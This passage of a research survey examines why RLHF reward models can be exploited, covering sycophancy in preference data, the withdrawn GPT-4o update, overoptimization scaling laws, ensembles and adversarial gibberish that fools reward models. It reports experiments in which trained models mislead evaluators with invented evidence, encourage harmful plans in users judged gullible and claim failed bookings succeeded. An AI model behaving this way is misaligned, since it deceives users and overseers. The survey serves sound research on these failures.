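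Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by using a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this grading to HH-RLHF, to votes by users of the comparison website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

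| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters clearly preferred agreement with bad moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disliked it, so the bias depends on who judges and what they think the task is. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mark the correction as wrong. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

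The HH-RLHF column suggests another way for a reward model to become sycophantic. The raters in this dataset favoured agreement strongly when the user had the facts right and only weakly when the user's moral claim was invalid. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model that cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones may learn to reward agreement in general. Correcting the labels would not fully remove this exploit, because many of the labels that produce it are already correct.

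Even raters with no liking for agreement can reward agreement with a false claim when they do not know it is false. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception and one that explained the error. The workers were not the users who held the belief, and they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, and it preferred the false response for 45% of the hardest ones.

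The Claude 2 preference model did worse when the truthful response corrected the user without giving reasons, and preferred the sycophantic response 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic responses, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related preference model. Still, it shows that a search can find sycophantic responses that the model prefers to truthful ones. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of 4,096 responses from a policy told to be sycophantic, about 75% of the answers to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when they used a scorer that always preferred truthful responses.

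Results with an ordinary policy were mixed. Best-of-32 sampling against the same preference model reduced two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased two. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results in three open models tested after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and otherwise lowered it or left it the same. All three models used direct preference optimization or a close variant, so the study does not test separate reward models, but it does suggest that most sycophancy does not originate in preference labels.

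### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The most prominent real case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

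OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as the new signal. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' reactions. A larger trial of the same kind would have made the company more confident without revealing the problem.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had made several changes at once, including changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it did not publish an experiment that removed them one at a time. The episode is good evidence that users reward flattery and that a developer can miss it. We can't tell from it how much of the flattery came from the ratings and how much from how they were converted into a reward signal.

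### Raters under the same strain

Raters might also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress or distressing material changes what people reward, for instance by making them favour immediate emotional validation. If each rater's state varied independently around a stable preference, the effect would be much like random noise. If many raters were tired or distressed for months, the average label would shift, and agreement between raters would not reveal it because they would all have shifted together.

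Even a small correlation between raters' errors makes a large dataset much less informative. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.05, a thousand labels estimate the average only about as precisely as 20 independent labels.

So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make predictions and propose an audit, but they don't report a measured effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers. Public preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw beforehand, so outsiders can test the hypothesis only indirectly.

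### When the system changes the judgement

The biases above exist before training starts, but a policy can also produce responses that make raters' judgement worse, and raters may be poor at noticing their own errors. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, so a written justification is a weak check on a label.

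*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes a policy's errors harder to catch. In one task, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to test each one. Both tasks had known solutions, so Wen and colleagues could count the evaluators' mistakes before and after the model was trained.

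| Task and source of reward | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so the extra approvals did not come from less effort. The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

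A larger panel would make this worse. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and five evaluators voted independently, an increase in individual approval from 46.7% to 70.2% would raise majority approval from 44% to 84%.

The study is much weaker as evidence about what RLHF normally does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the policy saw only the opening of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. In those cases the policy could not learn to answer correctly. The reward models did not see the story at all, so they could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

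Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, full stories and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they put the shortened stories back, the policy learned little, but the reward hacking did not return, so the change of model or prompting mattered too. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two systems.

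Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique. They argued that many companies have to shorten inputs, and that a reward model without the story resembles a rater with no time to read it. The second argument is reasonable for some jobs, but the labels for the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study whose judges had no time limit and could consult other evidence. Perfect labels would not have helped a reward model that was not given the story, so by the relabelling test its exploits were not inherited from raters. The human results still stand for the answers that people judged. Training against a poor reward produced errors that fooled human evaluators, who had no part in the training.

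A policy trained on user feedback has more ways to earn high ratings, because it can use what the conversation reveals about each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without a separate reward model. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users' harmful plans when they wanted approval. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and gave worse ratings when it reported the failure.

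In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it advised everyone else properly. Encouraging everyone would have lost reward with the other 98%, but a policy that adapts to the user can exploit the 2% without that loss. The harmful behavior was almost invisible in the averages, and on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity the model scored the same as before training.

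Language models played all of these users, and the user descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the policy still targeted gullible users after Williams and colleagues removed the explicit hints. The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit a small group of biased raters, but not how many real users would reward such behaviour. Paid raters are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about them, so it has to find tricks that work on most of them.

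*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace test set, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to deceive).

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against AI judges whose instructions either stressed or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. They chose values likely to favour sycophancy, and stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. When the values were chosen at random, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

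### Why perfect generalization would not be enough

A reward model with no generalization error can still be exploited if the raters' judgements are wrong. Such a model would predict exactly how raters would choose between any two responses, including responses unlike any in its training data. If raters approve a wrong answer because it quotes invented evidence, the model would give that answer a high score, and a policy could score higher by inventing evidence.

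Better generalization could even make it easier for a policy to find falsehoods that convince raters. A reward model that predicted raters' judgements perfectly would guide the policy toward the most convincing falsehoods. If the reward model predicts only roughly what raters find convincing, a policy that optimizes against it may instead end up writing text that no person would accept.

Fresh labels can correct a reward model that has wrongly learned to reward length, but they would not help once the policy has learned to mislead raters, because the raters would overrate its new answers. Their approval would keep rising, with no sign of overoptimization. Wen and colleagues could see the problem only because unhurried readers and thorough program tests had already established which answers were correct.

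## Are reward models still exploitable when their labels are consistent?

One can test how much raters' errors contribute to exploits by removing the raters. Gao and colleagues took every label from a gold reward instead, and the reward models trained on these error-free labels were still exploitable.

### The experiment

The gold reward was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work on following instructions. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but this gave noisier results. They made 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

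They then optimized policies against these reward models, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 60,000 and PPO with no KL penalty. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the trained reward models' scores kept rising.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer had a gold reward of 0.48. Among a hundred responses, the model gave its highest score, 0.90, to a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a gold reward of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

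### The shape of the decline

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and R the gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward improves at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

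Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the same divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Plotting gold reward against the trained reward model's score instead makes the two methods look much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak.

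As explained earlier, independent and normally distributed scoring errors would slow the rise in gold reward but not reverse it. If X is the gold reward and Z is the error, the share of any gain in score that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This share is always positive, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where its scores predict gold reward less well.

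### Model size and data

Larger reward models reached higher peaks and declined more slowly. Under reinforcement learning, the same value of the constant *a* fit reward models of every size, so larger models did better because their *b* was smaller. The constants that varied with size changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count.

More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes instead of one on a small dataset did not change the gold reward, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The labels were equally correct in both cases, so the gain came from training on more responses.

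A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend heavily on the training settings.

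### Replications and the limits of a gold reward

Coste et al. and Dai et al. later found overoptimization with clean synthetic labels and public models. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee et al. (2025) used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and found a milder failure. During reinforcement learning against a standard reward model, the gold reward levelled off in the second half of training but did not fall. The basic finding has held up, although the size of the decline depends on the models and on how far one optimizes.

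All these experiments are limited by using a neural network as the gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' study, it had the same GPT-3 architecture as the models that learned from it. Its preferences may be easier for such models to learn than a person's. The gold reward and the trained models may also overrate the same responses, which would then look like improvements. Both effects would make overoptimization look milder than it is.

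The gold reward can also score unusual responses incorrectly. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 responses was a serious definition of a pothole, and the gold reward scored it above "A sponge". Some of the measured decline could therefore be error in the gold reward rather than a real loss of quality. The experiment still shows that a reward model can fail to track the source of its labels, even when that source is always consistent.

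### What perfect comparisons leave open

Reward models can still be exploitable when their labels are consistent, partly because comparisons do not fully determine a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what a learner could know about a reward from unlimited comparisons. In their setting, an agent acts over many steps and earns a reward at each one, while raters compare whole sequences of steps.

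If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, their comparisons determine the reward completely except for the reward on steps the agent cannot reach and changes that add the same amount to every sequence's total. The reward on unreachable steps matters if developers later use the reward in a new environment where those steps become possible, because no comparison has constrained it.

Perfectly consistent raters always choose the better sequence, so their comparisons show only the order of the sequences, not how much better one is than another. Bradley–Terry raters sometimes choose the worse sequence, and how often they do so shows the size of the difference.

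For example, suppose responses A, B and C have true scores of 10, 9 and 0, and C is dangerous. A reward model that scores them 10, 9 and 8.9 agrees with every error-free label. If the reference policy writes each response a third of the time and β is 1, optimizing the true scores would almost eliminate C, but optimizing the learned scores would leave the policy writing C about 20% of the time.

This failure is serious, but it isn't overoptimization, because quality can fall under stronger optimization only if the reward model ranks some responses wrongly. Here the learned ranking is correct, so best-of-n sampling is unaffected, and a smaller β would make the policy write A almost every time.

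### Where the data are thin

Reward models easily misrank responses because real datasets cover so few of the possible ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 strings of just ten tokens. The reward model has to score nearly all of them by their resemblance to a few thousand or a few million examples.

Suppose that true quality depends only on accuracy, but the better response in every training pair is also more detailed, by the same amount that it is more accurate. A reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of accuracy and detail, with both weights starting at zero, will learn equal weights. It will predict every label correctly, however many such pairs it is trained on. If the policy then makes a response one unit less accurate and three units more detailed, the reward model will score it higher even though its quality is lower.

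*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows that thin coverage can make a reward model exploitable even without shared features. In its example, the first of three responses has a true score of 1 and the other two have 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, training can always lower the loss by raising its score further, and a fully optimized policy will always choose it. For any dataset size, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with three responses in which the policy chooses a wrong response at least 9% of the time.

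This example depends on one label that favoured the worse response by chance, even though the rater followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If labels always favoured the better response, training would instead push the third response's score down without limit. That score would also be wrong, but it would not push the policy towards the third response.

New comparisons on the policy's own responses should help if coverage is the problem. Gao and colleagues predicted the size of the benefit but did not test it. They assumed that the coefficients a and b stay the same each time developers collect labels and retrain the reward model. Dividing the same distance d into k rounds would then add b·d·log k to the gold reward. At the distance where the gold reward peaks in a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one.

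### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the better response in a test set. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of optimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 combinations.

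More accurate reward models generally led to better policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 would be perfect. But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

If scoring errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, accuracy would be all one needed to know. Wen and colleagues solved this case numerically, but it also has a simple exact solution. The share of the predicted improvement that is real would be

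$$\sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

A reward model with 65% accuracy would deliver 21% of the improvement it predicts, one with 75% would deliver half, and one with 90% would deliver about 90%. Some measured results were clear outliers from this relationship. With one choice of gold reward, the gold score hardly fell under best-of-n, while with another it fell for nearly every reward model, even at similar accuracy.

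This shows that average accuracy can hide the errors that matter, although the flipped labels mean it is not a clean test of consistent data. The most informative test pairs also depended on the optimization method. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the test compared top-ranked responses with middling ones, since PPO pushes the policy towards the top of the range. For best-of-n, comparing middling responses with poor ones predicted results better.

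### Scores that spread too far

Hong and colleagues propose a more specific cause inside the network. The final layer of a reward model turns a response's embedding, which they call its hidden state, into the score

$$r = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\psi$$

Here h is the hidden state, w is the vector of weights in the final layer, and ψ is the angle between them. The double bars denote the norm, or length, of each vector.

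Bradley–Terry training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. The norm of the weight vector w stayed close to 1, so the network widened the gaps by moving hidden states apart, and the norms of those states became more spread out. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread makes scores unreliable on unfamiliar responses. Perfectly consistent labels could make the problem worse, because there would be no conflicting labels to limit the gap between two scores.

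Researchers trained Llama and Qwen reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 51,000 comparisons of responses from 17 chatbots, labelled by ArmoRM. On new prompts answered by the same chatbots, the rank correlation between the standard reward model and ArmoRM was 0.705, meaning they ordered about 85% of pairs the same way. When four other chatbots wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.587, or about 79% of pairs. Since ArmoRM supplied all the labels, this drop is generalization error.

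Hong and colleagues then added a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch. This reduced the spread of the norms and improved agreement with ArmoRM on both familiar and unfamiliar responses. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward kept rising where it had levelled off before. A different loss that pushed scores further apart lowered accuracy. Removing the influence of the norms altogether also made reward models worse, so the norms must carry some useful information.

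Hong and colleagues' claim that the spread is the main cause of overoptimization is less certain. They describe the penalty as acting on extreme scores, but its derivative depends only on the batch's average and is the same for every response in the batch, so an extreme score gets no more correction than any other. The penalty may work for some other reason and reduce the spread only as a side effect.

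The gains were also uneven on RM-Bench, a reward model test that does not use a synthetic gold reward. With the strongest penalty, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy ones. Its overall accuracy did not change.

### A proof that some exploitable pair almost always exists

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a learned reward will almost always rank some pair of policies differently from the true reward. The paper is mainly about world models, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions, but its theorem also covers rewards and recovers a result that Skalse, Howe and others proved in 2022.

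The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a set of available policies that includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Neither reward may give all policies the same value, and the two rewards must not rank all policies in the same order. Under these conditions, there are always two policies where one scores higher on the true reward and the other scores higher on the learned reward.

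The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises one reward's average and lowers the other's, the policies before and after the change are the required pair. If no such change exists, the two averages rise and fall together across all nearby policies. Each average is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so the two cannot agree in this way on a small region and disagree elsewhere. The two rewards would then rank all policies identically, which the theorem rules out.

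In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have true scores of 10, 9 and 0 and learned scores of 10, 9 and 8.9. A policy that always writes B averages 9 on both. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 5 on the true scores but 9.45 on the learned ones. The worse policy therefore gets the higher learned average, even though the learned scores rank the three responses correctly.

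Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem still holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies. It also holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, but not for a finite list of policies, where a different but safe reward usually exists.

This is a much weaker notion of exploitability than the one that matters in practice. Changing the 9 to 9.01 in the true scores would be enough to create a disagreement, and the theorem does not show that a policy would find it or that quality would fall during optimization. Small errors can only cause small disagreements: if no score is off by more than 0.1, the two rewards cannot favour opposite policies by more than 0.1 each. The danger therefore depends on how large the errors are on responses that a policy might write.

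### Failures that no rater would cause

Some large errors are easy to recognize without asking raters. The harmless alterations in reWordBench lowered the accuracy of every kind of reward model that Wu and colleagues tested. They tested ten leading models with about 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not clearly more robust. Among the seven that output a single score, the model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations.

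Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. They had a language model paraphrase each response in the training data and added a penalty on the squared difference between the reward model's scores for the original and the paraphrase. They left the raters' scores unchanged. The table compares standard training with training on paraphrases.

| Type of pair | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs | Points lost to changes other than paraphrasing |
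|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 21.9 → 16.6 |

Training on paraphrases reduced the reward model's drop in accuracy on changes it had not seen in training, as different as typing errors and altered code. On difficult chat and reasoning, the drop shrank much more for these changes than for paraphrasing, where it barely shrank. Part of the reduction reflects a lower starting point, because accuracy on the original pairs fell in every category. But accuracy on the altered pairs rose in three of the four categories. These gains required no label corrections, so the standard model's failures on these pairs were at least partly generalization error.

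Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found much larger errors. They searched for meaningless text that would score well on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts scored 17.5 on average. Two versions of the search produced gibberish that averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the more successful version, all 800 pieces of gibberish outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

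Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 26 points corresponds to odds of about 200 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish. Careless or biased raters might explain why a reward model favors flattery or length, but they are unlikely to explain why it scores gibberish this highly.

### Would ordinary optimization ever find such inputs?

The score of such text arguably doesn't matter, because a chatbot would never write it. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this objection. Random strings of tokens scored −3.4 on average and never beat the GPT-5 answer, so a policy would not earn high scores simply by writing nonsense. The search that found the high-scoring gibberish had no KL penalty and was designed to explore text outside ordinary language.

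A KL penalty would make such text very hard to reach. Suppose a piece of gibberish is 2,000 tokens long and the reference policy assigns each token a thousandth of the probability it assigns to a token in a normal answer. A score 26 points higher would offset the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.002. Best-of-n sampling is even safer, because it can only choose among responses that the original policy generates.

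The objection is much weaker for errors on ordinary text. Padding an answer or using a familiar phrase adds little KL divergence, so even a modest scoring error can be worth exploiting. The responses behind the decline that Gao and colleagues measured under best-of-n all came from the unoptimized policy, although it sometimes took thousands of samples to find them.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity to wording matters at more realistic levels of optimization. They drew 64 responses to each prompt and selected the best using either the standard reward model or the one trained on paraphrases. They also trained policies on the selected responses. Across these tests, outputs obtained with the paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases, which may have favoured these outputs. Still, the improvement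 suggests that errors over wording affect ordinary optimization.

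## With real human labels, how can the two sources be told apart?

Researchers disagree about whether overoptimization is a failure of generalization. In *Lecture 9* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert says it "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem". Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, blame the exploits they could not remove on reward models that extrapolate badly to unfamiliar responses, which is a generalization problem.

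The two claims are about different networks, so both can be true of the same training run. Lambert means that the policy has not overfitted, since it also earns high scores on new prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues trace the problem with the score to the reward model.

A reward model's score can be a bad measurement for different reasons. Lambert's lecture lists three sources of error from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, who worked on the scaling laws for overoptimization. The reward model may be unable to fit people's preferences, it may overfit its training set, or the policy may be trained too hard against it. The second is a generalization error. The lecture also traces sycophancy to preference data that give too much weight to supportive, confident answers, which is a fault in the labels.

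Experiments with a gold reward avoid the problem by defining the labels as correct. With human labels, researchers have mainly either trained several reward models on the same labels to see where they differ, or asked people whether they agree with a reward model's preference.

### Training many reward models on the same labels

In an early version of the first approach, described by Lambert, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. As the policy moved away from its starting point, that model came to score it higher than the other did. The gap reveals errors that depend on which comparisons a model was trained on, but not a bias that most raters share, because both halves of the data would contain it.

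Eisenstein and colleagues varied the training much more thoroughly. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying in the helpfulness dialogues of HH-RLHF, and summarizing news articles without factual errors.

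On unseen pairs from the same datasets, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on dialogues, with standard deviations below 1 percentage point. But the models often disagreed about which response was best. Given 16 replies to the same dialogue, two models chose the same reply 55% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 44% of the time if they had different pretraining.

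Each model's scores for its own choices were also too high. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries for each Reddit post, the average score rose by 2.21 on that model, by 1.96 on models that shared its pretraining, and by 1.68 on models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared with different pretraining. All the models were trained on the same labels, so this difference can't reflect a preference that the raters expressed. It might still have been smaller with correct labels, since flipped labels made the scores of Coste and colleagues' reward models differ more.

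Combining five reward models removed much of the seed-specific error, especially when the models had different pretraining. The effect was clearest in reinforcement learning on the dialogues with the smallest reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 and measured quality with a much larger T5 reward model. Quality fell from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the average of five models that shared their pretraining, and only from 1.51 to 1.22 with the average of five models that had different pretraining.

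The larger T5 model was trained on the same labels as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on those labels, and its evaluations showed more overoptimization. One would expect this if some of the errors came from the labels or from something else that all the T5 models had in common.

### The exploits that every model shared

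Eisenstein and colleagues looked for sharp differences between the optimized policies' outputs and the training data, and found five that ensembles did not prevent. In the dialogues, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50% for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

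These exploits probably have different causes. Only about 8% of the dialogue replies in the training data were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected replies. The labels therefore did not obviously favor lists. They could still have led the reward models to favor lists indirectly, for example if raters liked well-organized replies and the models treated a list as a strong sign of organization.

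The raters of the Reddit summaries slightly preferred longer ones and ones that copied more. The reward models may have learned this real preference and then extended it to summaries much longer than any the raters had seen. For the news summaries, the labels covered only whether one text follows from another. A short summary without numbers is less likely to contain a factual error, so the reward could be accurate and still favour summaries that leave out too much.

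Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared failures to extrapolation. Ensembles tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but they can agree confidently about responses far from the training data. When a policy reaches such responses, there is then no disagreement to reveal the error. However, all 25 models for a task also shared their labels, their architecture and the web text used for pretraining, any of which could have caused a shared error. The method therefore puts only an upper limit on the errors caused by label bias, because it rules out that cause for errors specific to one seed but can't identify the cause of errors common to all seeds.

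### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Adding more reward models does not remove this ambiguity. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. In simplified form, let q be the true quality of a response and eⱼ the error of model j, so that its score is

$$r_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

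Here h can be any quantity that varies from response to response. Suppose five reward models all give padded answers two extra points. Their scores would be the same if padding made answers two points better and the models had no such bias. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about quality from outside the models.

Averaging has the same limit. If J models have errors with equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

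$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. In one test with real models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because it used another learned judge to measure true quality. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in such a measure is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole panel. Two measures with independent errors would solve the problem, but good ones are hard to find. When they compared two held-out judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where human preferences are needed most.

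### Asking people about the exploited feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used human judgments as the outside evidence. They chose five features that reward models are suspected of overrating: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to add more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, avoids confusing the effect of the feature with other effects of rewriting.

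Three people judged each pair, and Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority verdict with the choices of four public reward models. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork dataset. Their choices differed from the majority verdict on 39.4% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

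The averages hide large differences between features. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people did so about equally often. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, much more often than people did.

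On sycophancy, both people and reward models chose the more agreeable answer roughly half the time, but they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs. This disagreement may be only weak evidence about the reward models, because the human votes were so inconsistent. The agreement figure that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that the three voters were unanimous on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs that had a majority. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time, or slightly less often if they could also declare a tie, as these voters could. Even a perfect reward model would often disagree with a majority that was close to random. The length votes were no more consistent, with about 16% unanimous, although people clearly leaned towards the shorter answer.

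### What had the training labels favoured?

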